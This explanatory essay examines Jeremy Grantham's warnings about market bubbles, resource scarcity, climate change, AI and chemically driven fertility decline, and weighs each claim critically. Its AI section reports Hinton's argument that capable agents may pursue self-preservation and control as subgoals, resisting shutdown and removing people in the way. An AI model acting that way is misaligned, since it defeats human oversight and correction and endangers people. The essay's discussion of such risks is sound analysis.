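# Jeremy Grantham on AI as a long-run threat alongside climate change and population decline

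## Who is Jeremy Grantham, and why does an investor warn about civilization?

Jeremy Grantham, born in England in 1938, is an investor who has spent most of his working life in Boston. In 1977 he co-founded the investment firm Grantham, Mayo, Van Otterloo & Co. (GMO). As its strategist he made his name by warning clients of bubbles, in which asset prices rise far above their long-run trend and, he says, always fall back. Since the late 2000s he has also written at length about threats to civilization. He began with climate change and the depletion of soil, metals and oil, and later added toxic chemicals, falling birth rates and artificial intelligence. In 2026 he published a memoir, *The Making of a Permabear*, with the financial historian Edward Chancellor. "Permabear" is market slang for an investor who is always pessimistic about share prices, a label Grantham disputes.

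Some of Grantham's concern with resources predates his career. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jeremy Grantham on Investing in Green Tech* (2022), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that his grandparents raised him during wartime in the Yorkshire coal town of Doncaster, in a household with Quaker habits that reused everything. "When I see waste, I twitch," he said.

### The forecasting record

To identify bubbles, GMO's analysts fit a long-run trend to a price and look for levels at least two standard deviations above it, which chance alone would produce about once in 44 years. In 1999 the firm presented 28 major past bubbles, all of which had fallen back to trend. Near the market peak of 2000, Grantham challenged about 2,000 professionals to name an exception. Nobody did, he recalled in *Always Cry Over Spilt Milk*, his part of a GMO quarterly letter (2016). The letter lists three collapses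 as the defining events of the firm's history, because GMO avoided at least some of the losses: Japanese shares in 1989, American technology shares in 2000, and American housing and finance in 2008. Grantham wrote in Fortune in September 2007 that US housing was in "genuine bubble territory", as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis*, an interview for the same magazine.

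Grantham concedes that timing is his weak point. A manager who calls a bubble too soon can lose his clients and his job before the market falls. In 2021, Grantham published a warning letter on the theme of "waiting for the last dance." The S&P 500 fell by about 25 percent between January and October 2022, but it recovered after the release of ChatGPT, and in April 2026 he was still waiting for the larger collapse. In 2022, Cowen asked him how three or four earlier "superbubbles" could support such a confident forecast. Grantham agreed that there were few cases, but he thought they were so alike that he was willing to bet on the next one.

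He has also been plainly wrong. In GMO's *Pavlov's Bulls* (2011), he admitted that he could not explain how American profit margins had reached a peak while so much labor and industrial capacity stood idle. But he is not always bearish. He turned bullish in March 2009, close to the bottom of the financial crisis, with a letter called "Reinvesting When Terrified".

The money he made funds the Grantham Foundation, which held about $1.5 billion in 2022. He told Cowen that it should have been $10 billion, had his execution been as good as his ideas. Half of the foundation's principal was in young companies developing green technology, about 45 investments in all, including one that aims to extract three or four times as much lithium from brine. Grantham therefore has a financial interest in the energy transition he recommends. He raised the point himself, joking that people would suspect the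 foundation of bribing the politicians behind the 2022 US climate law.

### From share prices to finite resources

Oil prices led Grantham from studying markets to worrying about long-run dangers. For about a century, oil's inflation-adjusted price had swung around a flat trend of $16 a barrel. The trend rose to about $35 after the OPEC cartel asserted itself in the 1970s, and from about 2003 it seemed to rise again, to about $75. By GMO's usual rule, this was a bubble and would burst. Grantham decided in 2005 that it was a paradigm shift, his term for a price permanently leaving its old trend. He then asked why the prices of other finite resources should not do the same.

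He answered in *Time to Wake Up* (Grantham, 2011), the letter he still treats as the turning point. In it he built an equally weighted index of 33 commodities, from iron ore to wheat. After inflation, the index fell by 1.2 percent a year from 1900 to 2002, or more than 70 percent in all. Throughout that period, miners were digging deeper for poorer ore. In his illustrative figures, this raised costs by 2 percent a year, but productivity rose by 3.2 percent. He called this balance a historical accident. Between 2002 and early 2011, prices regained everything they had lost in the previous century, a bigger surge than during the Second World War.

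He attributed this mainly to demand from China, which by then consumed 47 percent of the world's coal and 48 percent of its iron ore. He also worried about food, because growth in crop yields had slowed from 3.5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1.2 percent, even though farmers were using five times as much fertilizer. Population was still growing at over 1 percent a year.

Grantham used probability to argue that high prices meant scarcity. If iron ore was still on its old declining trend, the chance of a price as high as that of 2011 was 1 in 2.2 million. The chance was 1 in 48,000 for coal and 1 in 17,000 for copper. Grantham wrote that at such odds he would normally doubt the data, but GMO had checked it three times, so he concluded, "Then I don't believe the trend!" The calculation assumes that prices are normally distributed around their trend, which makes extreme values very rare.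 The prices could also have reflected an unusually large bubble, but he discounted this because commodity buyers are mostly professionals who need the goods, and few speculators can store wheat in bulk.

Grantham backed the price data with a simpler argument, that compound growth of anything physical must end. He put it to a group of investors, most of whom had doctorates in mathematics. He asked them to suppose that the ancient Egyptians had started with one cubic meter of possessions and increased the volume by 4.5 percent a year, the rate at which the world economy was then growing. How much would they have owned after the 3,000 years that their culture lasted?

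At 4.5 percent a quantity doubles about every 15.7 years, so 3,000 years contain roughly 190 doublings. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. Nineteen sets of ten therefore multiply it by a thousand nineteen times over:

1.045^3000 ≈ (10^3)^19 = 10^57 cubic meters

That would not fit into a billion solar systems. His audience had guessed that it would cover the planet miles deep, or make a pile reaching to the moon. At 1 percent growth the multiple is still 9 trillion, and at 0.1 percent it is 20, which he thought was about the most any society could sustain for a few thousand years.

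The arithmetic is right: physical volume cannot grow at 4.5 percent a year for 3,000 years. But it doesn't show when growth must stop, and another 30 years at that rate may be quite possible. It also doesn't apply to growth in the value of things that use no more material than before. Grantham accepts this, and in the letter he calls for "qualitative growth" in place of quantitative. He needed the prices to show that the limit was close.

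### The race

Two years later, in *The Race of Our Lives*, Grantham (2013) was more hopeful. He began with *Immoderate Greatness*, in which the political scientist William Ophuls argues that civilizations are bound to overreach and fail. Grantham found the case persuasive but too bleak, because solar and wind power were becoming cheap and people were choosing to have fewer children, two pieces of luck that no earlier civilization had. Iran's fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, had dropped from 7 in 1960 to 1.6, and Bangladesh's from 7 to 2.2. He called the decline "our last best hope" and scolded economists for discussing it as a threat, though he has since come to fear it himself.

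By the time of *The Race of Our Lives Revisited*, a 2018 white paper from GMO, clean energy had advanced much faster than Grantham had expected. Solar electricity had fallen from $400 per megawatt-hour in 2009 to $55 in 2016, and battery packs from $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $165. Grantham was confident that the world would have enough cheap green energy within 40 years and probably full decarbonization within 80. But the forecasts he used still had fossil fuels supplying over half of all energy in 2050, and he expected the planet to have warmed by 2.5 to 3°C before decarbonization was complete.

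Grantham thought the damage from climate change would show up in the food supply. Warming brings heavier downpours, which cause most soil erosion. In one Iowa county, the topsoil thinned from 14 inches in 1850 to 4.8 in 2017, close to the minimum of 3 or 4. One study he cited projected that climate change alone would push US farm productivity back to its 1980 level by 2040. GMO's staff combined this projection with erosion and the slowing growth of yields in a chart, and concluded that US grain yields in 2040 would very likely be below those of 2018 even if farmers adapted. Grantham called the chart "distinctly homemade". It combines separate projections with a guess at adaptation, so it is better read as an illustration of how the losses could add up than as a forecast. More broadly, Grantham and White (2020), in *Climate Change*, expected the economy to go green, but only after damage that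 was "perhaps enough to destabilize our political system".

Economists' estimates are much milder. Cowen cited work that puts the cost of warming by 2200 at 5 to 10 percent of world output. Grantham called that "utterly trivial" and replied that no climate scientist he had asked expected a stable global society at 5°C. Cowen answered that 5°C is unlikely. Their real disagreement is about warming of 2 or 3 degrees. Grantham expects societies to fail in many places at that level, but this is his judgment and he gives no estimate of his own.

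### Why slow dangers go unheeded

Grantham starts his explanation with the market, where he thinks investors look a very short way ahead and assume that today's conditions will last. He told Cowen that he counts on the market being wrong on any horizon beyond two years.

Companies have a further reason for neglect, which GMO's 2018 paper calls the "tyranny of the discount rate". A firm values future income by marking it down for every year of waiting. At 15 percent a year, a common hurdle for new investments, a dollar due in 26 years is worth about two and a half cents today. In Grantham's illustration, the devil offers a farmer triple profits for a century, but under a footnote in the contract the farm will lose 1 percent of its soil each year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the deal is worth $5.6 million, compared with $2 million for honest farming. Grantham says any business school graduate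 would sign, though no soil would remain after 100 years. In conversation, Cowen asked him why farmers, who own their topsoil, would let it wash away when they stand to gain by keeping it. Grantham cited capitalism's failure to protect the commons, but privately owned soil is not a commons. The discount rate is a better answer, because it explains how an owner can maximize the value of his land while ruining it.

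Grantham also attributes the neglect of long-run threats to human nature. He argues that for most of history humans could not store food and had to survive the week, so they never developed much feeling for distant problems or large numbers. He told Lichtenberg that optimism helped people survive and that pessimism probably didn't help much. As evidence of misplaced confidence, he cites an international test in which American students ranked 28th of 40 in mathematics but at the top in how well they thought they had done. His evolutionary explanation is conjecture that he has not tested, and anyone who believes it can easily use it to dismiss people who disagree. When he gave his "running out of everything" talk to a discussion group, nobody agreed with him. They told him that the human mind is infinite even if resources are not. He attributed this to faith in human exceptionalism, and observed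 that the Maya had the same brains and collapsed anyway. On metals, at least, the group turned out to be closer to right over the next few years.

### The case against scarcity

Their objection is an old one. When a material becomes expensive, people find more of it, use less or switch to something else, which is why forecasts of exhaustion have repeatedly failed. Grantham knew this history, and recalled in *Time to Wake Up* that the economists who predicted shortages in the 1970s had underestimated cheap supplies and that prices kept falling. He thought 2011 was different because prices were now rising, as the pessimists had predicted.

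By the end of 2015 GMO's index had fallen two-thirds of the way back to its old trend. In the 2016 letter Grantham called his outlook for mining "a major error" and said that China had fooled him, along with the heads of the mining companies. Chinese consumption of iron had grown by 16 percent a year from 2000 to 2011, then shrank by 4 percent a year from 2013 to 2015, after miners had spent $1.25 trillion on expansion. He now attributed 60 percent of the price surge to China, 20 percent to speculation and only 20 percent to lasting scarcity. Grantham had studied bubbles for decades, but he had mistaken the bubble in metals for a paradigm shift. He had warned in 2011, though, that a slowdown in China combined with good harvests would probably make prices fall sharply.

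Reason's *Sliding Down the Super-Cycle* described the admission as resource doom "postponed indefinitely". Grantham had conceded less than that, since he still held that cheap oil was running out, that fracking, a drilling technique, offered only a brief reprieve, and that food faced intractable long-term problems. Within months GMO's *An Investment Only a Mother Could Love* (2016) again predicted higher prices for many commodities over the coming decades. The record since then is mixed. In a sequel with the same title, White and Grantham (2020) reported that commodities had lost 18 percent after inflation over the decade to the end of 2019, and oil 35 percent. GMO (2022) countered that a leading commodity index had risen by almost 500 percent between the start of 2000 and March 2022. But prices in 2000 were close to their low for the century, and a series that begins there includes the whole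 boom that Grantham described in 2011, so it cannot show that prices have climbed since.

Cowen challenged him on this, asking whether the boom was a Chinese episode that had ended, and whether prices would drift down for 50 years as population shrank and economies used less material. Grantham answered that slower growth does not replenish finite resources. He compared humanity to bacteria that have found sugar in a petri dish. After 32 doublings they have room for only one more, and their past growth doesn't show what will happen when they reach the edge. He still thought the 2011 paper was "much more right than wrong".

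The comparison assumes that the rim is in sight, which is what Cowen was asking Grantham to prove. It also leaves out substitution, which Grantham himself relies on. Minutes earlier he had said that known lithium reserves would supply about 5 percent of what a green economy needs, so batteries would probably switch to sodium or potassium, which are hundreds of times more plentiful. By 2026 he was citing geology to Lichtenberg, saying that copper ore that once held 4 percent metal now holds 0.6 percent or less. That decline is real, but ore grades were also falling through the twentieth century, while his own index lost 70 percent of its value.

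## What dangers from AI has he named, and how strongly?

Grantham's main worry about AI is that machines will far exceed human powers and that people will be bad at controlling them. He made this case in an interview on WealthTrack, an American television program about investing, broadcast on June 30, 2023. Hopkins quotes the passage in *Jeremy Grantham*.

### The argument of 2023

Grantham began by noting that opinions on AI diverged widely. Some very bright people dismissed it as a parrot, and others expected it to double productivity for decades. He said that AI was "not my specialty", but that he did specialize in looking further ahead than other people.

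He then asked what would happen if someone linked a million machines so that whatever one learned, they all learned at once. People can't do this, so he said it would be "a pretty unequal struggle". Computers had held the advantage for 60 years, but it hadn't mattered "because the computers were stupid". Now they were becoming fairly smart, and he thought they could only get smarter. If the million devices had an IQ of 200, he said, people would panic and rush to destroy or limit them "before they get ideas above their station", a reaction he completely understood. He agreed with those who wanted to regulate AI, but judging by humanity's record, he thought regulation was "not our strength" and the whole business was extremely risky.

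He held some of these views much more firmly than others. He was certain that, over decades, AI and computing power would give machines "powers way in excess of human beings", provided only that society stayed coherent. That condition is more significant coming from him than from most people, because he expects climate change to break societies in many places. His doubt about regulation was a judgment about human nature, much like his view that people neglect slow dangers. He gave no probability or date for disaster and did not explain how it would happen.

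In the same interview, Grantham was willing to give a probability for a stock market crash, which he put at 70 percent, as Pringle (2023) reported for Fortune in *Legendary investor Jeremy Grantham says the stock market has a 70% chance*. He had lowered the figure from 85 percent because enthusiasm for AI might keep share prices up. He guessed that the bubble would deflate within a year or two, before AI's real effects arrived, and called AI's short-term implications for the market "utterly trivial" beside the larger risk.

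Readers of the coverage could easily have missed that larger risk. Pringle's article covers the market and the clash of opinions but not the danger. The program's own summary, in WealthTrack's *Jeremy Grantham’s Views on Climate Change, Bursting Market Bubbles and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions only a possible "major impact on the future of the economy".

Grantham's timescale of "decades" already looks slow. By late 2026, AI models had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading companies that build them. This doesn't refute him, because something that happens in a few years also happens "over decades". But the word suggests the same timescale for AI as for soil erosion, and a listener in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that there was plenty of time to write the rules.

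The IQ of 200 is best taken as a figure of speech. IQ scores rank people against each other, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, only about one person in 76 billion would score 200, and about 8 billion people are alive. AI's abilities are also very uneven, so a single score would describe them badly.

### Do machines share what they learn?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had made nearly the same argument a few weeks earlier. He told the BBC in May 2023 that digital systems were like 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them learned.

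Hinton was describing something that engineers do routinely. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output. To train a large model, engineers run many identical copies of it on different batches of data. Each copy calculates how the weights should change to reduce its errors on its own batch. The training software then averages these changes and applies the average to every copy. With K copies, the update in its simplest form is:

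new weights = old weights − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here g₁ is the first copy's gradient, which gives the direction in which its errors rise fastest, and the step size is a small number that limits each change. After the update the copies are identical again, and each has gained from data that only one of them processed. People can't share learning this way because no two brains have the same wiring. A person who learns something has to put it into words, and the listener has to work it out again.

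Companies normally freeze a model's weights on release, however, so the copies that answer millions of users don't learn from one another. If someone teaches one copy a new fact, that copy holds it as text in the conversation and its weights stay the same. The software may save a note for the same user's next visit. AI agents working as a team can also exchange messages and files, but this is closer to colleagues passing notes than to Grantham's million devices. Every copy gains the knowledge only if the company later trains a new version on the conversations it has collected.

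Grantham's picture therefore fits the way companies build AI better than the way people use it. He could have made a simpler argument from copying. A human expert takes decades to train and can't be in two places at once, while a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as it has computers for. This advantage holds even if the copies never learn anything more. But identical copies make identical mistakes, and a trick that fools one will usually fool the rest. Rival companies also don't pool their weights, so the world's machines are not one linked system.

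### Why would the machines do harm?

Even if Grantham is right about machines' powers, they wouldn't necessarily use them against people. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without threatening anyone. With the phrase "ideas above their station," he hints that very intelligent machines would refuse to stay subordinate, but he doesn't explain why.

Hinton's explanation, reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, is that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody sets out to misuse it. A subgoal is a step toward some other goal. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a month-long project. The agent can't finish if someone switches it off, and it will finish sooner with more money, more computers and wider access. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any task, so a capable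 enough agent might pursue both even if nobody programmed it to be hostile. People who could interfere would then be in the way. Hinton said of present AI systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

How dangerous this is depends on how single-mindedly AI systems pursue their goals and whether developers can train them to accept interruption. An agent that treats stopping when told as part of its job has no reason to resist. Grantham doesn't discuss these factors in his WealthTrack argument. He gives a reason to think people would lose a struggle with machines, but he assumes the struggle would happen.

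Hinton has also proposed a remedy, which is for companies to give AI models "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025) reported the proposal, made at a conference in August 2025, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton reasoned that people won't be able to dominate superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, so they should look for cases in which a less intelligent being gets its way with a more intelligent one. The only case he could think of was a baby and its mother, where the baby has power only because the mother cares what happens to it. He argued that an AI that cared about people in this way wouldn't want to remove the instinct even if it could, just as most mothers wouldn't want to stop caring about their children. He conceded that he didn't know how to build such an AI.

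The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A mother loves her baby, but she decides when it sleeps, what it eats and where it goes. A superintelligence with the same feelings might keep people safe and comfortable while making every important decision for them. That would be much better than extinction, but people would still have lost control.

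Grantham and the podcaster Steven Bartlett discussed the maternal instinct in The Diary Of CEO's *Billionaire's WARNING* (June 25, 2026). According to its chapter list, about seven minutes of the hour-and-three-quarter episode cover the real risks of AI, the maternal instinct and what happens if AI lacks benevolence. A later chapter is about which jobs AI will replace first. According to a machine-written summary, Video Highlight's *Billionaire's WARNING*, they also touched on whether anyone can define benevolence well enough to program it, and on the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine that causes catastrophe by pursuing a harmless-sounding goal too literally. The summary doesn't show which speaker said what, so it isn't evidence of Grantham's own position on any of these questions.

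### Stronger words in 2026

Early in 2024 ThinkAdvisor, a publication for financial advisers, said Grantham had given it his long-term outlook for AI. Directly after this it quoted him as saying that he specialized in "long-term, underrated negatives", of which there was currently "a rich collection". MacroBusiness (2024) repeated the two sentences together. Grantham doesn't mention AI in the quotation, though its placement makes it sound like a verdict on AI.

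He was much more explicit in Morningstar's podcast interview *Jeremy Grantham*, recorded shortly before Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX went public in 2026. The expected price valued SpaceX at $1.7 trillion. Grantham said that 90 percent of the company's projections depended on its AI business, which he considered third-rate.

Grantham would bet "at least 90%" that the shares would crash. The only alternative he saw was that AI would advance so far that everyone's life became totally different, and then "we'll be lucky not to be bossed around by our automaton friends". Later in the conversation he went further, saying that if AI was so good that $1.7 trillion was cheap, human lives would be "clearly at very severe risk". He wouldn't wish that on the species, so he thought people should hope that AI was hype.

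Arnott printed excerpts from her interview in *Jeremy Grantham on SpaceX*, one of them under the heading "AI: 'I Wouldn't Wish It on Our Species'". The excerpt includes the condition Grantham attached to that remark, but anyone who reads only the heading will think he was judging AI in general.

Grantham's 90 percent was a bet on SpaceX's share price, so the remaining 10 percent is not his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. SpaceX shares could become worthless because Anthropic or OpenAI had built something better, and the world would then still have very powerful AI. Grantham comes close to making this point when he says that those two companies are kicking SpaceX's AI "around the block".

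A crash should comfort people less than he suggests. In another 2026 podcast, Buyside Digest's *Stop Ruining My Perfectly Good Bear Market*, he called AI an "outrageously important idea" and said that bubbles are "magnificent ideas that are overhyped". On that view, share prices can collapse while the technology keeps improving. In 2023 he was nearly certain that machines would surpass people within decades, and he did not withdraw that in the Morningstar interview. If he still believes it, a crash would at most delay the danger.

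He also complained to Morningstar of an "almost chronic lack of controls". He compared the way companies were releasing AI to letting drug makers sell their products without any testing, and said AI was "much more dangerous than any drug could be". The comparison is partly fair. Drug makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug, and the European Union's AI Act doesn't make AI developers wait for similar approval. But leading developers do test their models before release, and the Act requires the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. In the WealthTrack and Morningstar interviews, Grantham calls for regulation or regrets its absence, but he proposes no particular rule, test or agency.

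Grantham told Morningstar that people who predict productivity growth of 10 or 20 percent a year "have no idea what they're talking about". At 10 percent, output per worker would double about every seven years, and at 20 percent in less than four. He said that everything depends on energy, raw materials and food, and that all the brain cells in the world can't create something out of nothing. This is his old argument about compound growth, and it doesn't rule out a few decades of rapid gains. It also has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because an AI system could do harm, such as breaking into a power grid, without increasing material output.

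Grantham doesn't claim to know whether AI will end in catastrophe. In the May 2026 interview that Excess Returns published as *Full Transcript*, he said he couldn't remember another subject on which people disagreed so completely at every level of knowledge, up to Nobel Prize winners. He said AI would certainly change people's lives, but whether it would "kill us all or make us all rich" was a guessing game. This is consistent with what he said in 2023. He is confident that AI will become very powerful and thinks it dangerous to proceed with so few controls.

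### Monopoly, wages and jobs

Grantham has more to say about AI's effect on business, the part he told Excess Returns he thought he understood best. He starts with monopoly, arguing that since about 2000 fewer and larger companies have come to dominate every American industry, and that the government has done nothing to stop them. In his account, monopolists' profits rise, workers get a smaller share, inequality increases and the economy grows more slowly.

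One of the hosts asked whether AI would make the problem of monopoly better or worse. Grantham answered that AI was already turning monopolists into competitors. Until recently, most of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) either dominated a market or, as in cloud computing, shared one with a rival or two without competing hard. Now all seven, and perhaps 15 other companies, were spending enormous sums to compete in AI. He expected years of "a brutal competitive world", with "blood in the streets". Both phrases also appear in the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Blood in the streets’*. He didn't expect smaller companies to catch up easily or quickly. Although Grantham dislikes monopoly, he doesn't present it as a danger that AI is making worse, at least for now.

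He thinks AI will become an ordinary cost of doing business in the longer run. He recalled GMO's first minicomputer, a Prime, which gave the firm an edge for two or three years. Once its competitors had bought their own, nobody in the industry had higher profit margins because of computers. He expects the same of AI, and called the argument "incontrovertible".

This is a good argument about companies that use AI but a much weaker one about companies that sell it. Investment firms got no lasting profit from owning computers, while Microsoft, which sold the software that ran on most of them, earned exceptional profits for decades. Earlier in the interview, Grantham himself said that software tends toward "winner-take-all" and that whoever gets there first is hard to dislodge. If one company's AI became good enough to speed up its own improvement, that company's lead might grow instead of shrinking.

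The minicomputer story also leaves out wages. GMO still needed its analysts after it bought the Prime. If AI can do their work, competition may well return profits to normal and pass the savings to customers, but the analysts will still have lost their income. Grantham does not forecast job losses in the Excess Returns or Morningstar interviews, and he attributes workers' falling share of income to monopoly, not AI.

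## Why does he fear toxic chemicals and falling fertility?

Grantham thinks that synthetic chemicals are making it harder for people to have children, and that this will speed up a fall in births that already threatens some countries. He made the case in *Rising Toxicity and the Threat to Capitalism and Life Itself*, a paper GMO published in March 2025. By "toxicity" he means the cumulative harm that chemicals introduced since the Second World War do to people and nature.

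### From chemicals to a weaker economy

Industry makes about 350,000 chemicals, and Grantham says companies tested almost none of the new ones for long-term safety. Some are endocrine disruptors, which interfere with the body's hormones. A hormone works by fitting into a receptor in a cell, and a synthetic molecule of similar shape can block the receptor or activate it at the wrong time. The risk is greatest in the womb, where hormones direct the growth of the reproductive organs, so a mother's exposure could lower her son's sperm count for life. Grantham's main suspects are phthalates and bisphenols (both common in plastics), the long-lasting "forever chemicals" called PFAS, and many pesticides.

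Grantham blames toxic chemicals for a fall of more than two-thirds in average sperm counts over 50 years, a similar fall in testosterone, a weaker sex drive, and a US miscarriage rate that, adjusted for age, rises by 1 percent a year. He says these effects contributed to a drop in annual births worldwide from 142 million to 130 million in twelve years. Standard projections put world population above 10 billion in 2100, but he expects 6 or 7 billion, and perhaps only 2 or 3 billion by 2200.

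When fertility falls, the economy has fewer workers to support more retired people, and companies lose customers. Grantham writes that when a town with 40 restaurants has enough customers for only 20, all 40 suffer during the decline. Voters who feel poor will also be less willing to pay for action on climate change.

Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast The Great Simplification, asked Grantham in late 2024 whether machines could make up for the missing workers. Grantham said that AI and "intelligent cyborgs" don't go to the supermarket, so capitalism would still run out of buyers. But a smaller population with very productive machines could consume more per person, even if many companies sold less. He was more persuasive about care for the old, where he expects the worst labor shortage. Japan, which he raised himself, is a partial counterexample. Its number of 20-year-olds has halved, yet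 he called the country reasonably stable and productive.

Grantham wants to ban the worst chemicals, make companies pay for the damage they cause, and clear about 90 percent of the accumulated toxins within 60 years. He writes that the European Union has banned over 2,500 chemicals from cosmetics, Canada 573 and the United States 11, but he gave Morningstar a figure of 1,500 for the EU, so the counts are rough. Most chemical pollution stays local, so a country that acts alone gets most of the benefit, which isn't true of cutting carbon emissions. He told Hagens that if he were emperor of China, he would give a team of scientists six months to list the worst 20 percent of pesticides and industrial chemicals.

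He thinks it will be much harder to "detoxify capitalism", by which he partly means making family life attractive enough to eventually bring the fertility rate back to 2.1. He said governments have already tried some 200 "tricks" to raise births and that nearly all have failed.

### What a fertility rate of 0.7 does

South Korea is his main example. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at 0.7 each generation has a third as many babies as the one before:

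270 → 90 → 30 → 10

After three generations of 30 years each, births fall to one twenty-seventh of their starting level. At the same rate, 100 people, half of them women, have 35 children, and those 35 have about 12. This is roughly one grandchild for every eight grandparents, which is the image he uses.

The total population falls more slowly than this, because the older generations are still alive. The sum also assumes that the rate stays at 0.7. Grantham allowed that it might recover to 1.2, though probably not to 2.1. He was less careful with Hagens, when he projected that year's 6.1 percent fall in South Korean births forward for 24 years. South Korean births rose by 3.6 percent in 2024, the first increase in nine years, and the fertility rate edged up to 0.75. One good year doesn't solve the country's problem, but it shows why a single year's change is a poor basis for projecting decades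 ahead.

### Are sperm counts falling?

Grantham relies mainly on two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. The first, *Temporal trends in sperm count* (Levine, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2017), screened 7,518 abstracts and kept 185 studies, covering 42,935 men who gave samples between 1973 and 2011. It excluded studies that had recruited men because they were infertile, and separated men known to be fertile from "unselected" men, such as military recruits, most of whom did not know whether they were fertile. It then estimated the trend over time, adjusting for age, sexual abstinence and other differences between the studies.

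Among men not selected for their fertility in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, average sperm concentration fell 52.4 percent, from 99 million per milliliter to 47 million. The researchers found no significant trend in South America, Asia and Africa, where they had fewer studies. A simple line fitted to all the data, without the adjustments, showed a decline of only 28.5 percent.

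In 2022 Levine, Jørgensen and colleagues updated *Temporal trends in sperm count* to cover 223 studies and samples up to 2018. This time they found a decline in South America, Asia and Africa. Among unselected men worldwide, sperm concentration fell by 51.6 percent and the number of sperm per sample by 62.3 percent. Concentration also seemed to fall faster after 2000, by 2.64 percent a year compared with 1.16 percent over the whole period.

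That acceleration is less certain than it looks. The absolute annual decline grew by about half, from 1.17 million to 1.73 million per milliliter. It looks like a doubling in percentage terms because the later percentage is calculated from a lower starting level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the later figure runs from 0.24 to 3.23 million, so the data are also compatible with a steady decline.

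Grantham's "more than two-thirds" is larger than either of the researchers' figures. The rates of decline printed on his chart would take the average sperm count from 101 million in 1973 to about 35 million in 2018, but the researchers reported 49 million for that year, according to Fortune (2022). He told Hagens that academics won't extrapolate but that financial analysts are trained to make the best guess they can. He then assumed a further fall of 2.6 percent a year, which would halve the count in 26 years. If he had instead extended the researchers' straight line for the years after 2000, starting from 49 million, the average would reach zero by about 2046. Because the same data can give such different results, the recent trend is a poor guide to sperm counts in 2050.

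Some specialists doubt the decline itself. A skeptic quoted in *Analysis suggests decline in human sperm counts* (Cansfield, 2022) says that counting sperm is very difficult and that laboratories have simply become better at it. If older laboratories tended to count too high, better training would lower the counts even if fertility had not changed. *Temporal trends in semen parameters among men attending a fertility center* recounts a similar dispute from the 1990s. In 1992 Carlsen and colleagues reported that sperm counts fell from 113 million in 1940 to 66 million in 1990. Olsen and colleagues fitted a stepped line to the same studies and found a drop in the 1960s, then no change. Data for only 596 of the 14,947 men in those studies came from before 1950.

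Newer studies have added to the doubts. *Sperm concentration remains stable among fertile American men* (2024), a meta-analysis of 58 American studies with 11,787 men, none with known infertility, found no change in concentration between 1970 and 2018 before adjustment, and a rise in total sperm count. After adjustment for region and fertility status, concentration fell by 0.35 million a year. The paper judged this too small to matter clinically, though over 48 years it adds up to about 17 million.

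Nolan, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Semen Quality*, examined records of 15,413 men at a Dublin fertility clinic and found that median sperm concentration rose from 57 million in 2008 to 70 million in 2023. *No Evidence of Temporal Decline in Semen Parameters Over 17 Years* found no change among 12,151 clinic patients in southern India. These two results are weaker evidence about men in general, because fertility clinic patients aren't typical and the mix of patients can change. The American meta-analysis is a more serious challenge to Levine's findings because it covers the same kinds of men. Sperm counts may well have fallen in some places, but a worldwide collapse is far from established.

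The cause is even less certain. Levine's team tracked sperm counts over time, which can't show whether chemicals, weight, smoking or stress caused the decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study of sperm counts over time*, Sarah Martins da Silva, a reproductive medicine specialist, accepted the decline but said that "we genuinely don't know why". Grantham concedes in his paper that there is no academic consensus that chemicals impair human fertility. He points to experiments on animals, where the damage is clear, and to two small studies from Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital. In one, he told Hagens, men who ate the most pesticide on their fruit and vegetables had half the sperm count of those who ate the least. He called the studies "terribly insufficient". The men reported their own diets, and people who avoid pesticides may be healthier in other ways.

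### The 20-year and 40-year warnings

In April 2026 Grantham told Lichtenberg that experts who had studied the subject for decades expected that in as little as 20 to 25 years the average young couple would need help conceiving. In 40 to 50 years, he said, "the viability of the species is at risk." He repeated the 20-to-25-year forecast to Morningstar.

He didn't name the experts. One may be Shanna Swan, who co-authored both meta-analyses. Hagens says Grantham and other philanthropists help spread her message. Swan told The Daily Climate that a man's ability to cause a pregnancy drops steeply below about 45 million sperm per milliliter. Smithsonian Magazine gives a similar threshold of 40 million, above which extra sperm make no difference. An average of 49 million is only slightly above these thresholds, so if the decline is real and continues, it could soon start to affect fertility.

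But a low sperm count usually delays conception rather than preventing it. The World Health Organization sets its lower reference value at 16 million because 5 percent of men whose partners conceive naturally within a year have fewer than that. Scott Lundy, a urologist who led the American meta-analysis, told National Geographic that he saw no evidence of a steep fall in men's ability to cause pregnancies. Grantham told Hagens he guessed that half of couples might need help conceiving once the median reached 15 to 20 million, but added, "We have no way of calculating this."

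He also cites the WHO's estimate that infertility affects one in six couples, and told Morningstar that the share needing help had risen from zero over 30 years. He is wrong about the starting point, because Michael Hull and colleagues reported in the British Medical Journal in 1985 that at least one couple in six around Bristol, England, needed specialist help at some point.

The warning that the species will be in danger in 40 to 50 years is weaker still. Doctors can already inject a single sperm into an egg, and Grantham expects fertility treatment to grow enormously. His own paper puts the population at 2 or 3 billion in 2200, more than a century after that danger is supposed to arrive.

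### Unable or unwilling?

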